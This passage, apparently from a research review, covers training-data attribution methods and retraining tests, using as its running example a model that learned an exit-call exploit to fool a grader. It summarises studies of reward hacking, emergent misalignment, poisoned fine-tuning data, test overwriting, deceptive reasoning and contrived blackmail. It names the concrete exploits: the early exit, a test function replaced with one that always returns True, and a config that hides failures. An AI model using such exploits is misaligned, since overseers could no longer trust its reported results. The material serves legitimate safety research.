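The probe takes little compute to run, but that doesn't count the work of building it. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers wrote 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each from each model, both with and without a formatting instruction. They had to generate and grade about 3.2 million answers, more than four times as many as the judge had to read to rank the whole dataset. This step should be much simpler for the exit call, because a strict grader can confirm exploits automatically.

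The probe has not been tried on a grader concept either. Preference pairs are also unusually convenient because each includes a rejected version to subtract, which an ordinary web page lacks. Xiao and Aranguri leave open whether the method extends to supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Filtering first, or sharing the gradients

Preference data is small enough to score completely, but a pretraining corpus usually is not. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for all of it would cost millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would have to recompute them for every query.

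One solution from Grosse and colleagues is to filter the corpus before computing gradients, keeping the 10,000 sequences that a variant of BM25 ranks highest against the query. This makes the calculation feasible, but they warn that it "significantly biases the results". If two queries give different proponents, the influence scores may differ, or the filter may just have selected different candidates. The filter also removes documents that affect the model but share little wording with the query.

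For the exit call, a keyword filter would keep the pytest manual and scripts with exit calls. It would probably drop an essay about AI models that cheat, so the ranking could not show whether the essay mattered. An investigator could not then conclude that the exploit came from technical documents, because the filter would have kept few others. Semantic search would keep different documents, but still only ones that resemble the query. Adding a random sample of the corpus to the candidates would partly fix this. If documents from the random sample often outrank the selected ones, the filter is missing influential documents.

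The other solution is query batching, which scores a large unfiltered sample for many queries at once. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so the program can compute it once and compare it with every query's gradient before discarding it. Storing the query gradients takes a lot of memory, since each is as large as the model.

Grosse and colleagues compress the query gradients by replacing each layer's gradient matrix with a rank-32 approximation, stored as two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 4 million numbers to 160,000. In tests on a 52-billion-parameter model, the compressed gradients gave nearly the same scores as the full ones, although such a low rank isn't guaranteed to be enough once the gradients have been corrected for curvature. With this compression, the program could hold hundreds of query gradients in memory. For the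 exit call, a single pass over the documents could therefore cover the plain query, the contrast between graders and several honest control tasks.

### Compressing the documents: TrackStar

Query batching still needs a new pass when someone thinks of another query. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used for tracing facts, instead stores a compressed gradient for every document. For a document or query z, it computes

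G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇ℓ(θ, z) / √V),

and then the cosine similarity between the document's G and the query's G. V holds the average squared gradient of each weight, which the optimiser has already recorded during training, so dividing by its square root stops a few unusually active weights from dominating. P is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536. R is a curvature correction in this smaller space.

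A random projection roughly preserves dot products, but its small errors matter in a large corpus. When a simple projection maps two vectors of length one to 65,536 dimensions, the typical error in their dot product is about 1/√65,536, or 0.004. Among hundreds of millions of unrelated documents, a few would score above 0.02 by chance and could rank above a related document whose true similarity is lower. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the study, results were still improving at 65,536 dimensions, where the researchers ran into memory limits.

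The matrix R also helps with some of the syntax problem. Chang and colleagues noticed that the top results often imitated the template of their questions, so they estimated R partly from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. With many exit-call transcripts as queries, this would reduce the effect of pytest boilerplate. It might also reduce the effect of the exit call, which they all share, so the set of queries should include honest solutions.

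The researchers scored all 365 million passages of the model's training corpus, over 160 billion tokens, without filtering them first. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. One training step on a top TrackStar passage raised the probability of the traced answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for passages from keyword search. When the gradients were neither scaled to length one nor adjusted with the curvature correction R, the gain was only 0.04 points, mainly because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients and so rank high.

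Some of the top passages were still clearly wrong. A gaming podcast was the first result for the city where Cadillac was founded. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of a French word, one of the top results was a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English." For facts that appear more than 10,000 times in the corpus, fewer of the top passages stated the fact, possibly because the model had learned these facts early and their gradients were small by the end of training. The meaning of exit code zero surely appears that often, so a low score for the manual would not show that the model had learned nothing from it.

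### Software for running a trace

Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, combines these steps in one program. A user chooses the model, dataset, query, curvature approximation and type of compression in a configuration file. The library can either store compressed gradients for later queries or score each document's gradient against queries chosen in advance and keep only the score. Storing gradients makes sense for an investigator who expects to revise the query many times. Keeping only the scores avoids compression errors and needs little disk space, but every new query requires another pass over the dataset.

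Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times on different subsets and compared the results with each method's predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Even in this small test, the methods that can handle a pretraining corpus were the least accurate. SOURCE is a compromise that divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. For the exit call, that could mean MAGIC for the fine-tuning data and TrackStar for the rest.

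The library can also score each token separately, which helps when only two sentences of a long manual matter. The researchers tested token scores from MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biology text. Removing the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. Token scores need careful reading because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, the update at one token also carries information from the surrounding text, and the highlighted token is normally the one before the token the model is learning to predict.

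### Pooling the scores

Averaging influence scores over thousands of documents may be informative even when the scores of single documents are noisy. Matlin and colleagues considered single-document scores too noisy to show which parts of Olmo 3's pretraining data support social reasoning and which support science, so they averaged scores computed with TrackStar through Bergson.

Existing classifiers sorted about 1.1 billion web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins such as "Software Development, Tutorial". The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all. For each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, they averaged the influence scores over all the questions and all the sampled documents in a bin. Equal samples let them measure small bins as well as large ones, but the averages don't show how much each bin contributed in total.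 The bin with the highest score for the social-reasoning benchmark, "Literature, Customer Support", contains only about 34,000 documents, so it is very unlikely to be the source of most of the model's social reasoning.

To check the scores, the researchers used machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. If the scores are right, unlearning the influential documents should hurt benchmark performance more. It clearly did for social reasoning, but the effect was weak for science knowledge and absent for social-science knowledge, and for science reasoning, unlearning random documents hurt slightly more. Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for leaving documents out of training, since it can damage related abilities that the model learned elsewhere.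 The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

Pooling suits an exploit that draws on many similar texts. If testing tutorials scored high on average for the contrast between a weak and a strict grader, and other programming tutorials did not, that would be a useful lead even if no single tutorial stood out. But the bins would have to change. Matlin and colleagues left out the separate code and mathematics collections because the classifiers were made for web pages, so most scripts that contain an exit call would be missing. They also had no category for texts about graders or misbehaving AI, which would be scattered across software, science and fiction.

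The sample is also too small to find a particular article. The bin for software documentation contains over 14 million documents, so each had less than one chance in a thousand of being scored. An investigator could use the averages to choose a few promising bins and then score everything in them. Unlike a keyword filter, this method selects documents by their estimated effect on the model, but it would still miss a relevant article in an otherwise irrelevant bin.

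## How reliable the attributions are when models are retrained

An influence score predicts how a model's behaviour would change if it were retrained on different data. For example, if an article about exit codes ranks first for the exit call, the method predicts that a model trained without the article would be less likely to write the call. Researchers can check this with a retraining test, in which they change the data, train again and measure the behaviour. So far they have mostly tested fine-tuning data, and the results are mixed. In one recent study the rankings clearly predicted what happened, but in another they were often no better than picking documents at random.

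### What each test measures

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares predictions with many retrained models. A researcher draws random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training data, often half of it each time, trains a model on each subset, and measures the query f for each model. The attribution method predicts each value by adding up the scores τ(z) of the documents in the subset. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the measured and the predicted values:

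LDS = ρ( [f(θ(S₁)), …, f(θ(Sₘ))], [Σ τ(z) over S₁, …, Σ τ(z) over Sₘ] ).

A rank correlation depends only on order. Suppose a method predicts that four models, from most to least likely to write the exit call, are A, B, C, D, and the measured order is A, C, B, D. Then ρ is 0.8. Quirke and colleagues used rank correlations of this type to compare four methods on GPT-2.

The LDS is not very informative about documents with many substitutes, such as manuals on exit codes, because every random half of the corpus contains plenty of similar documents. Random variation between training runs also lowers the score, because two models trained on the same subset can behave differently. Computing the score can take hundreds of training runs, which restricts it to small models or small datasets.

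Testing whether a method can recover planted examples takes only one training run. A researcher might hide 20 demonstrations of the exit call among 10,000 honest solutions and count how many of the 20 the method ranks near the top. The test assumes that the planted examples cause the behaviour and contribute to it about equally. It also favours methods based on similarity, since planted examples usually resemble the behaviour.

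Remove-and-retrain is the test closest to the developer's problem. The researcher deletes the top-ranked documents, retrains, and compares the result with models trained after deleting the same number of random documents. If the behaviour does not weaken, the method may have ranked the wrong documents highest, or the deleted documents may have contributed to the behaviour while others with the same effect remained. A drop can also mislead, because a deletion that leaves the model barely able to write working code will probably also make it exploit its grader less often.

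### Early failures with planted examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran an early series of recovery tests, with mostly poor results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. With equal numbers of both, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92 percent of the time for Llama. When only 8 percent of the data was harmful, the rate fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 percent. For an answer explaining insider trading, the methods selected harmless examples about recycling paper and linear regression.

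Comparing the model's hidden states put a harmful example first 97.7 percent of the time on the same data, but only about half of the top 20 results were harmful. This method is related to the vector filter from Kowal and colleagues.

Li and colleagues offered three explanations for the failures, one of which is approximation error. Heavy damping reduces the formula to a gradient product, and they argue that even light damping does so in large models because their Hessians have low rank, meaning only a few directions have any curvature. But the curvature correction could still matter in those directions if their curvature is large. The test results fit the explanation, since methods with and without a Hessian often scored almost the same.

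Another explanation is that training had not converged. The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, and the accuracy of the influence methods went up and down as fine-tuning continued.

Li and colleagues consider the definition of influence the most basic problem, because it concerns changes in the weights rather than in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama's weights by a distance of about 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 0.24 percentage points after harmless fine-tuning and 90.71 after harmful fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the query's gradient, so two weight changes of equal size can have very different predicted effects.

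The study is now mainly of historical interest. It did not include EK-FAC, and most of its results measure whether a method found the expected examples, not whether those examples changed the model.

### Removing bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested EK-FAC in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by removing data and retraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing buggy code, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and repeated the experiment with bad automotive and educational advice. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, including what it would do as ruler of the world. The language model Qwen 3 32B graded the answers from 0 to 9, and they counted scores below 3 as misaligned.

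The researchers' query was Bergson's weighted sum of log-probabilities, with the judge's grades as the scores, so it contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. They removed a fifth of the examples and trained 12 models per condition, using four random initialisations and three data orders.

The baseline was WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses without using the internals of the model being trained. It labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so the examples were ranked by its confidence in that label. The approximate results for career advice were as follows.

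| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, even though it left fewer examples of bad advice to train on. The scores therefore capture effects of training that WildGuard's harmfulness ratings largely miss. When the researchers split the data into ten groups by score and trained separate models on each, the top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less. Misalignment mostly declined from group to group in between, so the scores are also informative in the middle of the ranking.

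Part of the difference may come from how much a model learns from an example in general. Models trained on only the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the original subject just under 80 percent of the time, down from about 95 percent. They were still misaligned on other questions, so a low score did not mean that an example was harmless.

The researchers built the query from the same questions they used to measure misalignment. This is a possible objection, but rankings from half of the questions worked about as well on the full set. The attribution method also mattered little. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, which is much faster to compute.

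The rankings vary more between models than between random seeds. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models of up to 14 billion parameters, all of which became misaligned. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for the other subjects. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores worked somewhat, but less well than filtering with Olmo's own. A developer who traces an exploit in one model and removes the documents before training the next is relying on the first model's scores to work for the second.

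The researchers could not explain why some examples mattered more. One of the most influential was advice that a person returning to work should claim they had spent their career break undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential was a recommendation that a software engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginners' course. Advice that a language model rated as clearly wrong and overconfident tended to have higher influence, but filtering by these ratings changed misalignment less than filtering by the influence scores.

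### Removing ordinary fine-tuning data

Every example in the career dataset was bad advice, whereas a normal fine-tuning set covers many subjects and teaches many behaviours. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported on removing documents from such a set in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They started from Olmo 3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a one-percent sample of the data that the Allen Institute had used. To save compute, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged, as Paulo and colleagues did.

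They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, a language-model judge and variants of the activation method from Xiao and Aranguri. They then removed the top 10 percent and retrained, and in another round did the same with the top 25 percent. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

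The result for validating feelings is the hardest to explain. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents combine "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", so removing 10 percent could easily have eliminated all of them. Yet the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest clearly reduced it. A model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse more often, but it did when the researchers added the top 25 percent of refusal examples to its training data. Xiao and Aranguri's successful removals also concerned a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, so the two studies' results are more consistent than their main findings suggest.

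In one other case, a probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks. But the retrained model scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour too, so that run had probably failed to produce a proper assistant.

The methods did work on planted data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then, for each method, removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

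| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the activation method, but the model retrained without EK-FAC's choices was misaligned twice as often as the one retrained without the activation method's. In Paulo and colleagues' mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC did not, yet removing EK-FAC's choices reduced misalignment slightly more. The share of planted examples a method recovers therefore does not reliably predict how much retraining without its choices will reduce misalignment.

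One reader of Rosser and Lee's post thought its title misleading, and one of the researchers agreed in the discussion that the results are not relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader pointed out that much of Olmo's midtraining data resembles its fine-tuning data, so a model could have learned these behaviours before the experiment began. The researchers had considered this and repeated two of the removals on a model without midtraining. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for the behaviour of validating feelings, which supports the objection.

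A third reader questioned the results for bold type. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from the training data and found that the model used bold in as many answers as before. The reader attempted a quick replication with Claude, and there removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of it. The midtrained model also used bold in 69 percent of its answers in the replication, compared with 29 percent in the original, which would leave much less room for fine-tuning to increase it. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

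### Redundant documents

Redundancy can explain much of the difference between these results. Suppose n documents teach an exploit and the model uses it at a rate of n/(n + 10). This formula is invented, but it reflects the assumption that the first few documents matter most. With 100 documents, the rate is 91 percent. If a method finds 75 of them and the model is retrained without those, the rate falls only to 71 percent.

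Influence scores also become small in this situation. Removing one of the 100 documents lowers the rate by about 0.08 percentage points. The 100 individual effects add up to a drop of about 8 points, but removing all the documents together would lower the rate by 91 points. An investigator who judged the documents by their individual scores would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of redundancy by fine-tuning language models on invented facts, so that they knew which documents contained each fact. Attribution got consistently worse when more documents stated the same fact and when the data contained distractors. They found that the evidence is usually in a few tokens of a document, so averaging scores over the whole text adds noise that obscures it.

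They also improved the results by computing the gradients from the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], instead of −log p. The gradient of the log-odds equals the gradient of log p divided by 1 − p, so it does not vanish when the model is already almost certain of a token. On another fact-tracing benchmark, this change improved the retraining results of every method they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9. Although it would not make the documents any less redundant, the change might also help with the exit call, because a model that has learned the exploit thoroughly gives that call a probability close to 1.

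Real influence may be spread even more widely than in the invented example. According to Anthropic's summary of the work by Grosse and colleagues, a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on a typical response, but the influence is still diffuse. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) argues that scoring single documents is the wrong approach for fine-tuning, because models often learn broad concepts that many examples share.

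Rosser and Lee's coding experiment points to the same conclusion. A model trained only on coding problems acquired most of the seven behaviours, although some were weaker and refusal did not increase. They suspect that the midtrained model already contains an assistant character with these habits and that almost any assistant-like data brings it out. In that case, no small set of fine-tuning documents is responsible for the behaviours. Whether an exploit works like refusal or like presenting both sides has to be tested. The exit call is specific enough that it may have few sources, but a general habit of satisfying the grader could have many.

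A document's effect can also depend on the other documents in the training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight model on reward-hacking examples whose prompts stated that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. When clean examples with an ordinary prompt made up 80 percent of the data, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16 percent. The researchers think the clean examples lead the model to associate the bad behaviour with that prompt rather than with the task.

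Removing the clean examples from this mixture would lower misalignment, so they would count as contributors in a retraining test even though they contain nothing objectionable. That result is causally correct, but it could easily confuse someone who expects to find an exploit's source by reading the top-ranked documents.

### Rewriting instead of removing

Removal tests may also fail because deleting an example is a weak intervention. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares deletion with replacement. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Training on Olmo's original answers produced little of either behavior.

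In 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about the year, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. Google DeepMind suggests that when prompts are dropped, the model still learns the behaviour from related behaviour in the remaining examples. A replacement answer gives the model something else to learn in the same situation.

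In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined rewriting with influence functions. Their target behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected the 2.5 percent of examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5 percent predicted to discourage it most. Then they deleted each group, doubled its weight, or rewrote its responses while keeping the instructions.

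Deleting or doubling training examples had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. Olmo 2 7B originally abstained on 47 percent of unanswerable questions. This rose to 50 percent after the researchers rewrote random examples, to 60 percent after they rewrote examples expected to encourage abstention, and to 63 percent after they rewrote examples expected to discourage it. Rewriting responses to answer instead of abstain made the models abstain less often.

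Refusals of harmful requests also changed little after deletion and much more after rewriting. Olmo 2 7B originally scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. It scored 0.83 after the researchers deleted the examples predicted to encourage refusal most, and 0.42 after they rewrote those examples to comply. Rewriting random examples lowered the score to 0.63. When the researchers rewrote the selected examples as refusals, the model became safer on several tests but also refused many more harmless requests.

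Influence scores can therefore locate examples where changing the response has a large effect, even if they predict the effect of deletion badly. But a successful rewrite does not prove that the original example contributed to the behaviour. If a developer rewrites coding examples to solve the task honestly and the model stops using the exit call, the new solutions may have taught it to be honest, whatever the old ones had taught it. Rewriting is a promising way to fix the behaviour, but testing whether the model learned the exploit from those examples requires removing them.

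Paulo and colleagues' removals did have the predicted effects, and the difference is still puzzling. Their dataset was narrow, and they deleted a fifth of it rather than 2.5 percent, both of which could make the effect of deletion easier to see.

### Thinly spread signals and disagreement between methods

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied traits that pass from a teacher model to a student model trained on its answers. Such a trait can survive even after researchers filter out every document that obviously displays it. A language-model judge works well when a document's connection to the trait is visible in the text, but it has little evidence to use when each document carries only a faint signal.

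Rosser and colleagues developed a method called GradDiff that needs no query, so it can identify a planted trait that the investigator does not already suspect. It could be useful when a model's tendency to please graders comes from thousands of unremarkable solutions. However, the tests used a poisoned and a clean version of the data, and a developer whose model has picked up an exploit by accident would not normally have a clean version to compare with.

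An investigator might have more confidence in a trace if several attribution methods identified the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examined how often this happens by comparing 12 methods using seven models and five fine-tuning datasets. The methods were based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words.

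Methods of different types agreed poorly. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. The researchers also measured how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same type. Across types, it exceeded 65 percent only between word overlap and embeddings. Even the higher figures need careful interpretation, because the test allows a method's order to be reversed for each query, so two methods could do well on it and still disagree about which documents belong at the top.

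Schoenegger and Roth advise that when a fast method preselects documents for a slower one, both methods should be of the same type. Running a keyword search before EK-FAC goes against this advice. For the exit call, a fast gradient comparison would be a better filter, although it needs far more computation. Methods that use the same gradients can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that they are accurate. The study included no retraining, so it cannot show which method is right when they disagree.

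### Why pretraining is harder to test

All of these retraining tests changed fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than all their attribution methods, even with only 25,000 examples and a small adapter. Testing a pretraining document takes far more compute, because every run has to repeat pretraining and all the later stages. Comparing two conditions with five runs each, to account for variation in reinforcement learning, would take ten complete training runs. Pretraining once per condition and repeating only the later stages would save most of that compute, but would not measure variation between pretraining runs.

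A smaller model may be a poor substitute. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that the influential examples may differ between models, and a small model might not learn the exploit at all.

For researchers who have only the finished model, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training it further, with suitable adjustments and averaging over runs, to measure how sensitive it is to particular training examples. An investigator could do this with the article about exit codes, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Like an influence function, though, this method measures the finished model's response, so it could miss an article that mattered early in training.

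The tests also trace only behaviours that appear after training on fixed examples. Models usually learn reward exploits through reinforcement learning, where they would train on thousands of their own attempts between seeing the document and learning the exploit. A ranking that correctly predicts the effect of removing a demonstration from fine-tuning data might therefore not predict how often the model cheats after reinforcement learning.

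## Whether documents about reward hacking cause reward hacking

Adding documents takes far less compute than removing them from a pretraining corpus. Researchers can train a finished base model on extra texts about reward hacking and compare it with a copy that did not get them. This tests directly what a trace asserts, which is that more text like the top-ranked documents would make the exit call more likely. If D is the original training data and S the added documents, the effect is

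Δ⁺(S) = log p(exit call | task; D with S) − log p(exit call | task; D).

A positive value shows that texts like S can cause the exploit, but not that they caused it in a model trained only on D. Suppose 10,000 added articles raise a model's rate of exit calls from 2 to 10 percent. The articles account for the extra 8 percentage points, but the original 2 percent could still come from manuals or from similar articles already in the corpus. Despite this limitation, the method lets researchers control the content, so they can write two sets of documents that differ mainly in what they claim.

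### Describing Claude as a model that cheats

Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in January 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional world. In the first set, 149.9 million tokens long, Claude reward hacks whenever it can and Anthropic's training tasks are easy to exploit. In the second, 92.3 million tokens long, Claude never reward hacks and the tasks are secure. Neither set demonstrates an exploit. Both use words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a keyword search.

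The researchers trained base models of several sizes on one set or the other, going through it three times. They then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat. In one task, the models had to write a persuasive technical review of a phone, and exaggerating its features or playing down its reported problems counted as reward hacking. The researchers told the models in the prompt to reason in a scratchpad that no overseer would read, and used a language model to judge both the answers and the reasoning. The table gives the results for XL, the largest model in the series, and for a base version of Claude Haiku.

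| Behaviour | No added documents | "Claude always hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two sets of documents with nearly the same vocabulary had opposite effects on the models. The effect on hacking is not large, and the measure is imprecise, because a harmless answer can meet a criterion such as "overly complex or pretentious language". The effect on reasoning is much clearer and grew with model size.

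One model, L, did not hack more after training on the first set, although it reasoned about reward more often. The researchers don't know why. The smallest model did not hack less after training on the second set, probably because 10 to 15 percent of its answers were off-topic to begin with.

The second set made XL reason about reward more often but hack less. Some of those documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, and XL seems to have learned both to consider reward and to follow the advice. The same document could therefore have a positive influence on a sentence about reward and a negative influence on the exploit itself.

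Test overwriting was the behavior in the study most similar to the exit call. After some reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers, Haiku received simple Python problems and the code that would grade its solutions. The grading code had a flaw, described in its comments, that let a solution replace the test function with one that always returns True. The model trained on the first set, 150 million tokens about Claude's habit of cheating, tried this in 0.09 percent of attempts, compared with 0.02 percent without added documents and 0.01 percent after the second set. It succeeded in 0.03 percent of attempts, and the other two models never succeeded.

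More realistic training then removed most of the damage. The researchers separately tried supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Each reduced test overwriting to zero, or close enough that the difference could be chance. The documents had also made Haiku more deceptive. That increase disappeared too, except under one kind of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. Milder effects, such as agreeing with the user's politics, sometimes survived but were much weaker. They persisted more through reinforcement learning than through fine-tuning, which the researchers attributed to the model training on its own answers in reinforcement learning.

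A further experiment suggests that later training can hide the effect of documents without removing it. The researchers fine-tuned the models to be helpful, after which they rarely reasoned about reward, whatever documents they had trained on. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both proper solutions and hacks that technically met the request. All the models hacked more, and those trained on the first set of documents also reasoned about reward substantially more often than the rest. Someone who tested the models just before this last stage would have concluded that the documents no longer mattered.

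### Supplying the exploit in documents or in a prompt

The documents in that study didn't tell the models how to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, trained a model on synthetic documents that described specific exploits, including the early exit. These documents made up 1 percent of the text in a further stage of training. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, taken from Anthropic's production training, where these exploits could work.

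The model learned to use the exploits. The documents had given it the ability to do so but had not made it more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. According to Jose and Stastny, the lack of added misalignment depended on one particular corpus, which linked reward hacking with misalignment, and on diluting it to 1 percent.

In a comparison condition, MacDiarmid and colleagues left out the documents and described the exploits in the system prompt instead. The model still learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The documents were therefore one way for the model to learn about the exploits, and a developer who traced an exploit to them and deleted them would have removed only that source.

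Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's weights or its production tasks, so it was unclear how general the result was. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's two openly available GPT-OSS models. They generated about 70,000 documents on three exploits, trained each model on them without mixing in ordinary text, then added a short round of instruction tuning. The prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention the exploits.

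The trained models learned the content. When the researchers asked them general questions about reward hacking, they mentioned the specific exploits 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. But without a hint in the prompt and before any reinforcement learning, the trained models rarely used the exploits, and the original models never did.

During the reinforcement learning that followed, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with a prompt describing the exploits, all four models learned to cheat. One possible reason is that the Olmo models were base models when they trained on the documents, whereas OpenAI publishes GPT-OSS only after post-training. The documents may have less effect on a model that has already learned to behave as an assistant,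 but the two families differ in many other ways.

Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone made the larger model in each family more misaligned, contrary to Anthropic's result. The content of the documents may matter more here than how diluted they are. Golechha and colleagues did not dilute theirs, which could explain the difference, but when Jose and Stastny diluted their own documents, which present reward hacking as acceptable, to several degrees, the initial misalignment did not go down.

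The follow-up's controls can't show whether the Olmo models would have found the exploits without the documents. Its baseline is reinforcement learning on tasks with the exploits disabled, which can show whether cheating makes a model misaligned.

### Documents that condemn the exploit

Yuepeng Hu and colleagues come closer to answering that. They trained four open models on 49,152 documents that describe the exit call and two related exploits as misaligned. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations, excluding any that mentioned the exploits, and started reinforcement learning with a prompt that did not hint at the exploits.

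Exploits appeared in all four models despite the condemnation. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly used the exit call, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B more often used the configuration file that makes failed tests look like passes. The smaller Qwen model started using the exit call later and used it less. All four had trained on the same documents, so the documents can't explain why the models differed in which exploit they used.

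The researchers also trained versions with only the documents and versions with only reinforcement learning. They report the results for these only indirectly, as the rate at which other models copied exploits after seeing the versions' passing solutions. When the solutions came from a version trained with both, the rate reached 85 percent for the most susceptible model. It was zero in nearly every test with reinforcement learning alone, and never much above 2 percent with documents alone. Presumably the solutions from these versions contained few exploits to copy, which would mean that models needed both the documents and the reward to learn the exploits. This won't hold everywhere, since two of the models in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic experiment learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without any added documents.

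An informal *research note on negated reward hacking* from June 2026 tested a stronger disclaimer than condemnation. Its author took the documents from the UK follow-up and added warnings that the contents were false at the start and end of each. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned about the exploits from these documents as well as from the originals. In reinforcement learning, the runs with either set of documents showed more cheating than the runs with none, which did not learn to cheat at all.

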